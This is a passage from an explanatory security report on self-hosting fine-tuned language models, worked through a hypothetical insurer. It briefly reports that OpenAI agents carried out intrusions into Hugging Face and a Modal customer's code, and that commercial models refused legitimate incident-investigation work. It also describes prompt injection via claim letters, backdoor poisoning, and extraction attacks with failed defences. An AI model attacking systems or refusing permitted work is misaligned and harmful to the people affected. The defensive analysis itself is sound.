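4. Computers that asked for the latest LiteLLM installed the malware.

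*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, points out that LiteLLM's source code on the code-sharing site GitHub remained clean, while the installed package was different. An engineer who had carefully read the public code would have found nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 hid the malware in LiteLLM's gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also added a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware worked even if no program used LiteLLM (Proulx, 2026). The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. On the insurer's build machine, it could have taken the keys to the training folder and the rented GPUs.

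The attackers also tried to delay the response by using a stolen GitHub account to close the public warning about the malware. PyPI still received 13 reports from users. One came from Callum McMahon, who used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and find out whom to contact (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

### How long the poisoned releases were available

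LiteLLM says the incident began at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and the releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. This figure is better because PyPI ran the site and blocked the package. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* independently gives about three hours.

The same difference explains why two download counts differ. Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public records for what was then thought to be a 46-minute window (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). PyPI counts more than 119,000 over the whole period. The rates are about 1,020 downloads a minute in Hnyk's window and 780 a minute overall, so the two totals are consistent. Neither is a count of victims, since one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

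The poisoned LiteLLM releases reached so many computers because those computers were set to install the newest version. Cautious projects pin their dependencies, which means they specify the exact version of each package to install. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not pin it in a way that would have avoided the poisoned releases. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each time.

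### Mercor and Meta

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data produced by specialists, suffered a breach that it linked to the LiteLLM compromise. Meta then paused its work with Mercor. A flaw in a scanner had led to the compromise of the LiteLLM package, which affected Mercor, a user of the package, and then Mercor's customer, Meta.

A supplier of training data may also hold instructions to workers, examples of good answers and scoring rules, which can reveal what a customer wants its model to learn. If the insurer paid a contractor to label claims letters, it would also be exposed to risks from every software package on the contractor's machines. The insurer can't inspect all of those packages, but it can replace the personal details in the letters, send only as many as the job needs, and have the contractor delete them afterwards.

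### What would have stopped the LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM's developers could have run the scanner in an environment without access to the publishing credential. They have since rebuilt their release process with isolated environments and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which issues a short-lived credential for each release. Malware running during a release could still steal that credential, but the thief couldn't use it days later.

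For firms that use such packages, the simplest protection is a lock file. It records the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because it can't detect changes to a file's contents. Either would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM releases, because they had new version numbers. LiteLLM's official server image pinned its dependencies, and customers who ran it were unaffected.

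Pinning only postpones the decision about when to update. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, for example, three days old. That is much longer than the roughly two and a half hours for which the poisoned LiteLLM releases were available. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. It also delays urgent security fixes, so a firm needs a way to let those through.

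How often a firm installs packages matters a great deal. If the insurer reinstalled everything once every three months, at a random time, the chance of hitting a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes would be

2.53 / (91 × 24) ≈ 0.12%.

An automated test that reinstalled the latest versions every two hours would certainly install a poisoned one. Automated systems also often hold powerful credentials, which is why this malware searched for them.

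The insurer could also have limited the damage by controlling outgoing traffic. A build machine needs to reach a few known sites and an inference server may need to reach none, so the insurer could have blocked both from connecting to unfamiliar addresses. The malware would still have collected the passwords but would have had trouble sending them out. Removing the package afterwards is not enough, and LiteLLM tells anyone who installed either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it.

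### Flaws in inference servers

An inference server is more exposed than a build machine because it accepts requests from many people. Its software is also young and changes quickly. Several of the worst flaws in that software involve pickle, but here the danger comes from messages instead of model files.

Large models often run on several GPUs, with a separate program for each, and these programs exchange data. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference servers packed this data with Python's pickle module and accepted it over the network without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could reach the right port could send a pickle message that ran code. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and found it in software from Meta, Nvidia and Modular and in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another, so using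 a different server didn't necessarily avoid the flaw.

Another vLLM flaw, disclosed the same month, affected ordinary requests. Some versions let users send lists of numbers instead of text, and the server loaded these without checking them properly. A specially made list could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. An insurer could have blocked this attack from its customers by checking that each request from its chat window contained only text before passing it to the model.

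Downloading a model can also endanger the server. In 2024 the security company Wiz found that Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, trusted a file location supplied by the site it was downloading from. A malicious site could make Ollama write a file anywhere on the machine and use that to run code. Ollama fixed the flaw before Wiz published the details, but servers without the update remain vulnerable. At the insurer, somebody has to follow the security notices for the inference server and have permission to restart it, even while handlers are using it.

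### Model servers open to the internet

Attackers don't need to exploit a software flaw if a server doesn't require a password. Ollama doesn't require one by default. This is reasonable because it normally accepts connections only from the same computer, but one setting opens it to the whole network. Engineers often change that setting so that colleagues can use the model, and if no firewall blocks outside connections, outsiders can use it too.

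In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 different Ollama servers that were reachable from the internet, in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other systems. The count covers 293 days, so fewer servers were reachable at any one moment. Many ran on home connections and did not belong to firms. Counts also depend heavily on the method, and a brief search by Cisco's researchers in September 2025 found about 1,100.

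A stranger who finds such a server can use the firm's GPUs and delete or replace its models. If the firm has loaded a fine-tuned model, the stranger can also try to extract the training data, without the request limits that a proper chat service would set. A server connected to tools is the most dangerous, because the stranger may be able to reach whatever those tools can reach.

The insurer should put its inference server on a private network and accept requests only from a gateway that checks who sent them. It should block all other access to the ports that the server's programs use to communicate with one another. It should also scan its internet addresses regularly, because an engineer who opens a test server for an afternoon may forget to close it. The scan will not find a server on a rented cloud machine that the security staff don't know about.

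## How do security staff and IT staff see the risks differently?

Security staff and IT staff probably worry about different parts of the same project, but no published survey appears to compare their views on models their own firm has trained. The closest one suggests that developers think first of misuse, and security analysts of unauthorised access. There is more evidence of a gap between senior managers and the people who work with the systems every day, with managers more likely to think AI risk is under control. Security companies ran most of these surveys, and they have a commercial interest in readers being worried.

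### Surveys that separate the roles

The closest comparison of security and IT staff is in Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, collected 183 valid responses between June and August 2025 from people who build, run or secure generative AI. Respondents chose their main risks from a list. Developers often picked misuse, security analysts picked unauthorised access, and business users were most concerned about privacy and regulation.

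Lakera gives no percentages for these groups, and such figures would not be very reliable. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for all 183 respondents and would be about 16 for a group one-fifth that size. Lakera also counted IT managers as business and product leaders, so its developers are only part of what a firm would call IT staff. Most respondents whose firms had adopted generative AI rented their models, and few fine-tuned or hosted one.

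Some of the difference may be in vocabulary. If a stranger's prompts get the insurer's chatbot to reveal a customer's address, a developer might call that misuse and a security analyst might call it unauthorised access.

Information Security Media Group's *Second Annual Generative AI Study* compares business leaders with security professionals. More than 360 people took part in the third quarter of 2024, and several companies sponsored the study. The business group included chief information officers, who usually run a firm's IT, but also board members and other executives. In the security group, 34% said their company had generative AI in production, compared with 16% of the business group. A year earlier, the figures were 13% for the security group and 17% for the business group. The two groups may well work at different companies, so the reversal could be due more to who answered than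 to how either profession thinks.

The groups also disagreed about who was responsible for securing generative AI. In the security group, 48% named the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs a firm's security, compared with 31% of the business group. Business leaders were more likely to name the head of the department using the AI, by 17% to 6%. At the insurer, the head of claims might therefore approve a new use of the model without telling the CISO, who assumes this can't happen.

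### Managers are more confident than their staff

Several surveys compare people of different ranks. The security company Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the US and UK from 1 to 8 May 2026. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* covers a survey of executives, staff and technicians.

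| Survey | What respondents said | Senior group | Less senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimdal, US | AI risk is under control | 29% of executives | 7% of mid-level practitioners |
| Heimdal, UK | AI risk is under control | 18% of executives | 11% of mid-level practitioners |
| Bromiley | The organisation has a formal AI risk programme | 50% of security leaders | 36% of practitioners |
| ASIS International | Tools or processes exist to respond to data leaks and prompt injection | 65% of top executives | 35% of staff |

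The SANS comparison has the clearest design because both groups answered an identically worded question. Bromiley concludes that the 14-point gap is a real difference in perception. But only 57 leaders took part, alongside 536 IT and security practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. If everyone answered the question, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from almost zero to about 28 points. Bromiley also acknowledges that leaders and practitioners may mean different things by a formal programme.

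Heimdal says that both gaps it found are statistically significant, but its announcement does not give the exact question asked or the number of executives surveyed. Heimdal also sells security products, so it benefits from finding that executives are overconfident. Still, all the gaps are in the same direction, so managers probably are more confident than the people below them.

None of these findings compare security staff with IT staff. The SANS practitioners include both groups. Of these practitioners, 34% worked at organisations that used custom in-house models for security work, but Bromiley does not report those practitioners' answers separately. At the insurer, the CISO and the head of IT might both be too optimistic, while an analyst and an engineer know that nobody has tested the latest adapter.

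### Security staff worry less about in-house models

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace, which sells security software, surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. It asked how concerned they were about the security implications of different AI technologies in their organisation, including in-house models. All of them worked in IT security, so the survey doesn't show how other IT staff see the risks.

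| Sector | Concerned about third-party models | Concerned about in-house models |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 87% | 71% |
| Financial services | 75% | 63% |
| Healthcare | 78% | 74% |
| Manufacturing | 78% | 71% |
| Education | 71% | 63% |

Darktrace labels these sector figures "extremely or very concerned", but the label is probably wrong. Across the whole sample, only 44% were extremely or very concerned about third-party models, and apparently 34% about in-house ones. Including those who were moderately concerned raises these shares to 76% and 71%, which are much closer to the sector figures. Security staff are therefore somewhat less worried about in-house models, but most are at least moderately concerned.

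The lower figure for in-house models may partly reflect respondents whose firms have none. Microsoft's *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security* surveyed 204 security and risk leaders, all at firms that were building or planning their own generative AI applications. They were highly concerned about both bought and custom-built applications, and 95% said their company needed security measures for them within 12 to 24 months. This is only weak evidence that worry rises once a firm starts building, because Microsoft asked a different question and sells such measures.

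Some security teams also treat self-hosting as protection. In Darktrace's survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation limited people to self-hosted tools or models to reduce the risks of generative AI. Such a team might inspect the insurer's project less closely than a vendor's chatbot, even though the project uses model weights trained by outsiders and dozens of software packages.

The same respondents worried most about exposing sensitive data (61%). Fewer chose attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning (34%), or supply-chain risks (23%). They answered before the LiteLLM and Hugging Face incidents of 2026, so supply chains might rank higher now.

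IT staff worry about data too. CIO Dive reports that in a SolarWinds survey of nearly 700 IT professionals, more than a third were concerned about the data used to train language models, and fewer than half thought their company's databases were ready for AI. These percentages are not comparable with Darktrace's because the questions were different.

### How the attacks in research compare with practice

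IT staff sometimes have good reason to doubt a warning from security research. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked whether real projects give attackers the access that published attacks need. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked directly on AI systems, excluding anyone who said they only used a tool such as ChatGPT. Many of the projects involved AI other than language models. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third party's model, as the insurer does.

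Every type of attack the researchers examined was possible against some of these systems, but published studies often assumed more access than attackers would usually have. Most of the poisoning studies they reviewed altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might alter it. In most studies of model copying, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, while practitioners usually allowed outsiders none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

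The objection about poisoning is weaker now than it was in 2023. Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors in fine-tuned models with fewer than 100 examples, whatever the size of the training set. An engineer's objection that nobody could alter a tenth of the insurer's letters therefore relies on an outdated estimate of how many an attacker would need to change.

A check of access permissions would not show whether the training data contains text written by outsiders. In the survey, outsiders could not reach the training data in 71.6% of cases. But only 47.1% of the practitioners in those cases said that none of their data came from public sources, and 10% said more than three-quarters of it did. Similarly, the insurer's IT manager could truthfully say that no outsider can open the training folder, but forget that the case notes include claimants' own words.

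### Different duties

People tend to worry about the problems they would have to deal with. That would explain why Lakera's developers, who watch how users treat a model, chose misuse, while its analysts, who often monitor logins and permissions, chose unauthorised access. A similar pattern appears among security staff of different ranks. ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption* describes a survey by Cobalt, a company that tests systems by trying to break into them. More security leaders than practitioners were worried about long-term threats such as adversarial attacks (76% to 68%), while more practitioners were worried about inaccurate outputs (45% to 36%).

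In the SANS survey, leaders worried most about whether suppliers' AI worked well and whether those suppliers handled data responsibly. Practitioners worried most about whether they could understand the AI's decisions. Their duties explain these results well, since leaders sign the contracts and practitioners have to act on the output, but none of the surveys tested that explanation directly.

### Different knowledge

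Security staff may know little about how models learn, and engineers may know little about how attackers work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied staff who monitor and respond to attacks. The researchers first let participants name problems with language models themselves. They then presented five specific risks, including invented answers and a gradual decline in performance, because the participants were security experts but did not necessarily know machine learning. The researchers therefore expected a gap in knowledge, but they did not measure its size.

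Teams that see more of their organisation's AI use also seem to worry more. Among UK teams that told Heimdal they had full visibility of that use, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. Visibility might cause the concern, or teams that were already worried might have bought better monitoring.

Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how much access their systems gave outsiders. That may be because the access depends on what the product is for. A customer chat window, for example, has to accept customers' messages, however much its engineers know about attacks.

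*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compares what 14 developers said about AI coding assistants with what they did. Most did not fully trust the assistants with security-sensitive code, and several had caught flaws in the past. But during coding tasks, none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out. The sample is tiny and the task was ordinary programming, but the results are still a reason not to judge a team by its survey answers or expect a training course to fix the problem.

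Managers' claims to know more also need checking. In an earlier Darktrace survey, 60% of CISOs said they knew exactly which types of AI their security tools used, compared with 10% of analysts and 14% of administrators, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *CISOs report increase in AI-powered cyber threats impacting their organizations*. The CISOs may have learned this when they chose the tools, or they may have overestimated what they knew, and self-ratings alone cannot show which.

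### Different incentives

A project team usually earns credit for launching a system, while a security team gets the blame if someone breaks into it. This probably affects what each group is willing to call a serious risk. The best evidence of such pressure comes from ordinary software. *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI*, a June 2026 report from Checkmarx, covers 2,350 CISOs, application-security managers and developers in 14 countries. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, reported that 95% of the CISOs had been pressured to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues, and that fewer than one in five developers secured AI-written code as they went along.

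The developers' explanation was that they made little use of security tools in their code editors, which suggests inconvenience as well as a lack of incentive. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how strong the pressure was or how often the CISOs gave in.

Senior staff disagree about whether security rules slow AI projects down too much. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *Cybersecurity 2028*, 49% of 1,013 executives said that new rules for governing AI created excessive friction. The sample included chief executives and finance chiefs as well as CISOs and heads of IT, so the figure does not show which of them objected.

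Cobalt's customers fixed 69% of the serious flaws it found across all types of test, but only 21% of those in language-model systems. Many firms lack the expertise to fix these flaws, and some flaws are in a model that another company built. The insurer's engineers can repair a missing permission check in an afternoon, but they cannot patch a base model's weakness to prompt injection. A security team might wrongly conclude that the engineers were ignoring its reports.

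### Late involvement of security staff

Security staff may also see a project differently because they join it after the main decisions have been made. Nate Lee, a CISO quoted by Lakera, says that security gets neglected unless a team builds it in from the start. This is plausible for organisations that build their own model, because some early choices are hard to reverse. If security staff first see the insurer's project a week before launch, the team has already trained the adapter on 200,000 letters, and replacing the names in them would mean training it again.

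The surveys do not establish that security staff are commonly brought in late, because none of the results reported here show when they joined a project. Some results suggest otherwise. In Information Security Media Group's survey, security professionals were more likely than business leaders to say their company had AI in production, which suggests they are not always the last to hear, though they may have been counting AI in their own security tools or staff using chatbots without permission. In the SANS survey, 76% of security teams had a role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68% in 2025, but teams with that role may still see each project too late.

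Different duties are the most convincing of these explanations because they fit both the roles and the ranks. Differences in knowledge and incentives probably widen the gap, but the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work. The explanation based on late involvement is still largely opinion.

### What each group might notice at the insurer

The following table is an illustration based on the insurer's project, and no survey has tested it. IT staff here include the engineers and the data team.

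| Event | IT staff would probably notice | Security staff would probably notice | Both might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data team exports the letters | Duplicates and missing fields | A folder that too many people can open | The finished adapter can reveal the letters too |
| An engineer downloads a compressed model | Its speed and the quality of its drafts | Malware, if a scan finds any | An altered chat template |
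| A software package has a new release | A useful bug fix | A release too new for anyone to have checked | Another package installs it automatically |
| The team retrains the adapter | Better or worse drafts | Very little, because no new supplier or software is involved | The model refuses fewer harmful requests |
| A claimant hides an instruction in a letter | An odd draft, which looks like an ordinary model error | Nothing unusual, because the handler may open the file | The odd draft was an attack |

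The last row shows how a firm could have all the evidence of an attack and still not recognise it. A handler reports that the model proposed a strange inspection date, and an engineer files the report under draft quality. The security team's logs show an authorised handler opening a claim file. Someone would have to know both that the letter came from outside and that a model can follow instructions in text it processes before they would think to check the letter for a hidden instruction.

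Retraining is easier to overlook because most people see it as routine maintenance. Security staff may have approved the model in January and have no reason to check it again in April, although by then the insurer is running different weights. The engineers know the weights have changed, but may not realise that retraining can weaken the model's refusals as well as improve its drafts. The insurer could address this cheaply by having the training software notify the security team whenever it produces a new adapter, and by putting odd drafts and security alerts in one list that both teams read.

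## Is a company's own model safer than a rented one?

A company's own model is probably the safest place for its most confidential text, as long as the company has staff to patch and monitor the server. Without such staff, renting is usually safer. A company can also have a cloud provider host an open-weight model, which removes much of the work but puts the text on the provider's servers. In October 2026, attackers broke into one such provider twice.

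### Who does what

If the insurer rents a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, its prompts go to that provider and the insurer never sees the weights. It could also have a host such as Fireworks AI run an open-weight model for it. The insurer currently runs its own model on its own machines. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* classes a model as self-managed whenever the firm manages the infrastructure, even in a private cloud on Amazon's machines. A firm that rents only the machines therefore still has to do the patching.

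| | Rented through a provider's interface | Open-weight model at a cloud host | Own model on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts and answers? | The provider, for as long as the contract allows | The host, and possibly its suppliers | The firm |
| Who patches the server? | The provider | The host | The firm |
| Who watches for misuse? | The provider, across all its customers | The host watches its platform, the firm its users | The firm alone |
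| Who can change the model without notice? | The provider, unless the contract fixes a version | The host can change how it compresses or runs the model | Only the firm, or an intruder |
| Who bears a breach? | The firm answers to its customers and may have a claim on the provider | The firm answers to its customers and may have a claim on the host | The firm |

NHIMG, which publishes security guidance, points out that self-hosting makes the team that runs the model responsible for access management, logging and patching. In return, the team can see far more of what the system did. If a handler reports an odd draft, the insurer's engineers can look up the exact prompt, the retrieved passages and the adapter version, provided they kept the logs. With a rented model, they could not examine what happened on the provider's side.

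### The case for owning

Falconer (2026) says in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that much of the enthusiasm for open-weight models is about control. Firms want to decide where their data goes and how the model behaves, and to be less exposed if a supplier disappears or changes its terms. Falconer works for Confluent, a data software company.

Running its own model also takes the insurer out of the dispute over 30-day retention, because the provider never receives any text that it could lose. This holds only if the logs, backups and monitoring tools stay inside the firm too. The insurer's own model also changes only when the insurer changes it. If the team tests an adapter in January, the same weights are still running in March, whereas a provider's update could change how a rented model responds to the insurer's standing instructions.

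Renting also makes many companies dependent on a few providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers' share of US enterprises' production use at about 88%. Its writer works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so the figure may be biased. But even if the true share is somewhat lower, one provider's new rule could disrupt thousands of firms at once.

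When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models "refused a large part of that work" because the provider's safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 instead and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirmed that the reconstruction was already under way when the two companies' teams made contact.

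The episode supports keeping a standby model more than it supports building one. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a firm that rents a model for all its daily work could still have a copy ready. It would need to test the copy before an incident, as Hugging Face recommends, and keep it on machines that an intruder in the main network could not reach. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

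### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI helps more than 10,000 customers run AI models. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Attackers reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

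One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. It used Fireworks to serve open-weight models and to classify customers' AI chats. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told the company on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Notion wrote to the affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the second breach. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and most of the stolen chats had no label identifying who wrote them. But the chats may have contained names or passwords, so Notion advised users to replace any credentials they had pasted in.

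Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Notion then discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". According to Yang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), Fireworks maintains that its inference service keeps nothing by default and that it has found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. The two accounts might be compatible if the chats came from stored files rather than the live service, but attackers got them either way. A customer cannot easily check whether a host is keeping its promise.

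The damage also spread to systems that Fireworks did not run. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. At Cursor, which makes coding software, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

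If these companies had run the models themselves, Fireworks would not have held their chats or keys. The insurer would still be partly exposed, because it trains its adapter on GPUs rented from a cloud company, and training leaves datasets and unfinished models on those machines. The insurer should delete both after every run.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and had added three more by 3 November. One of them, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its incident, so its customers have to find another supplier. The count does not show that hosts are less secure than their customers, because a host has many customers to notify, while a firm that loses data from its own server may never notice or may tell nobody outside. But hosts are attractive targets, since one break-in can give an attacker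 many firms' data and keys.

Many of the attackers wanted keys to rented models, which they can use or resell at the victim's expense. In one case Read and McCarthy traced, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes of the theft. Bulk use began four days later, with about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours. Greig reports that Google's incident responders at Mandiant have found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Firms can reduce this risk by restricting each key to certain network addresses, as David advises. That would probably have blocked the test call, which came from a residential address. A thief who got into the insurer's own server could use only the GPUs already there, so the handlers would get slower answers but the insurer would not get a huge bill.

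### The case for renting

Large suppliers have people on duty when most firms do not. According to Yang, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened, Saturday 24 October. The insurer's security staff might not have looked at their alerts until Monday. A provider can also fix a flaw once for all its customers, while every firm with its own server has to install the fix itself. The many Ollama servers open to the internet suggest that plenty of people who run their own models neglect much simpler precautions.

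A professional host may also isolate customers' systems better than the customers could themselves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into code that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in the customer's code, not in Modal's systems. If Modal's own account is right, the customer had only failed to secure its code, whereas a firm that runs its own model also has to secure the systems that run it.

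As of April 2026, open-weight models were close to rented ones on many tasks but behind on the hardest reasoning, according to VIPS's *Closed API vs Self-Hosted LLM*. On security, CAISI found that American closed models, with their developers' safeguards switched on, resisted hijacking for longer than open-weight ones. For a public chatbot, that resistance may matter more than keeping prompts inside the firm.

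### Theft of the weights

A firm that fine-tunes a model creates new weights that attackers could steal. In a rare public case, attackers reached customers' "incomplete models" at Fireworks, though it is unclear from that phrase whether they got anything usable. Even an unfinished model may have memorised some of its training text, so the insurer should treat a stolen adapter as a possible leak of the letters it was trained on.

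Adapters are easier to steal than whole models because they are smaller. If the insurer's adapter holds 1% as many numbers as the 60-gigabyte base model, at two bytes each, it takes up 600 megabytes. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the adapter takes 48 seconds to copy, compared with 80 minutes for the base model. An alarm for unusually large transfers could catch somebody copying a fully retrained model but miss the adapter. The insurer would do better to encrypt the stored adapter and let only the inference server and a couple of engineers read it.

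Confidential computing is meant to protect a model on somebody else's machine. The hardware blocks the machine's owner from accessing the memory the model uses, and encrypts data going in and out. It also produces a signed statement of which software is running. The insurer's systems release the key to the weights only if that statement matches the approved software. In principle, this would protect the letters and the adapter from a cloud company's administrators during training. It would not protect a copy left in an ordinary folder or stop someone with a stolen login from querying the model.

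### Imitation through queries

A rival can copy much of what a model does without ever getting its weights. They send it queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, record the responses *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and train a model of their own on the pairs

*D* = {(*q*₁, *r*₁), …, (*q*ₙ, *r*ₙ)}.

Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges. By September Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies, but it says it traced some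 of the accounts to specific researchers.

The accounts in the February case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a cap on exchanges per account would have caught little unless it was very low. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It detected MiniMax's campaign before it ended.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six methods of copying a language model. Each used 1,000 queries to a Llama model with 70 billion weights to train one with 8 billion. The copies averaged between 56% and 61% on six standard tests, but the smaller model already had many of these skills, so the scores do not measure how much it learned from the larger one. When the researchers varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four of the methods, accuracy stayed level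 for one, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two.

A copy can also do the same work without sounding like the original, which makes the copying harder to prove. One method came within a tenth of a percentage point of the best average accuracy, but its answers were the least similar to the original model's.

None of the defences worked against every method:

- **Query monitoring.** *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats imitation as a pattern that builds up over many plausible requests. In the benchmark, this detector recognised queries built from templates and follow-up questions but largely missed ordinary-looking ones. Two of the benchmark's researchers had built the detector, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.
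- **Altered answers.** Some defences change a model's answers to make them less useful for training. One of these hindered a single method of imitation and had little effect on two others.
- **Watermarks.** A watermark is a statistical pattern in the answers that a copy should inherit, but it often failed to carry over. Translating the answers into French and back weakened one watermark, although it also cut the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.
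- **Decoys.** *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a knowledge "honeypot", a trap for people who try to copy a model.

The insurer's model is at less risk of being imitated than one whose owner sells access to it. If customers use only the base model, a rival would need a handler's login to query the adapter, and could learn the insurer's style more easily by collecting its real letters. Access limits also work better here than at Anthropic, because it would be hard to fake thousands of handlers. But a dishonest handler's queries would look like normal work, so monitoring would probably miss them.

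### Matching the arrangement to the work

At an insurer, for example, lawyers and claims handlers have the strongest case for a model the company runs itself, because they work with legal advice, medical details and settlement limits. But the model's server needs a named engineer to patch it and someone to answer alerts at weekends. If the insurer cannot provide those people, a rented model with a zero-retention contract is less risky, and the insurer should never give it the documents that would do the most damage if leaked.

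A rented model is probably safer than the insurer's own for the customer chat window. Strangers would have no route to the server that holds the adapter, and the provider would help watch for abuse. The insurer should send only the details of that customer's claim, because the provider may store them. A small broker with one IT employee should probably rent for everything.

A cloud host is best for work that needs a particular open-weight model and uses data that would do little harm if leaked, such as rewriting policy wordings in plainer English. It is a poor choice for the claims letters, because the insurer would have to trust the host and its suppliers as well as the base model.

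Many firms will use more than one arrangement, as VIPS recommends. The software that routes each question to a model then becomes another trust boundary, because one wrong rule could send a confidential legal opinion to an outside provider.

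## Which controls, standards and laws apply?

There is plenty of official guidance for firms that modify someone else's model, but nearly all of it is voluntary. EU law can treat a firm that fine-tunes a model as the model's provider, with legal duties of its own, but the insurer's training would probably use thousands of times less computing power than is needed to qualify. The insurer therefore has to decide largely for itself what evidence it needs before releasing a model.

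### What a signature proves

The team that trains a model is usually not the team that runs it, which is why OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, promotes signing. The software computes a digital fingerprint, *H(f)*, of every file in the model's folder and lists them:

*m* = (*H(f*₁*)*, …, *H(f*ₙ*)*).

It then uses the signer's private key to compute a signature on *m*. The recipient recomputes the list from the files they received and uses the signer's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed a single weight or one line of the chat template, a fingerprint will differ and the check will fail.

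Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a free tool that engineers can use to check signed models. When they check a model signed through Sigstore, they have to state whose signature they expect, because an attacker can tamper with a model and still produce a valid signature by signing it under their own name.

A valid signature on a model shows that the files have not changed since someone with that key or account signed them, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. If someone had poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign backdoored weights, and a thief with the developer's signing key could sign anything. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore overstates what a successful check confirms when it says that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

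The insurer also has to sign files itself, because compressing the base model changes the weights and the developer's signature no longer matches. The engineers should check that signature on the original model, compress and test the model, then sign the result together with the adapter, chat template and standing instructions. They should keep the signing key off the build machine, because the LiteLLM attackers probably obtained a publishing credential through a scanner that ran in the build system.

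### Lists of components

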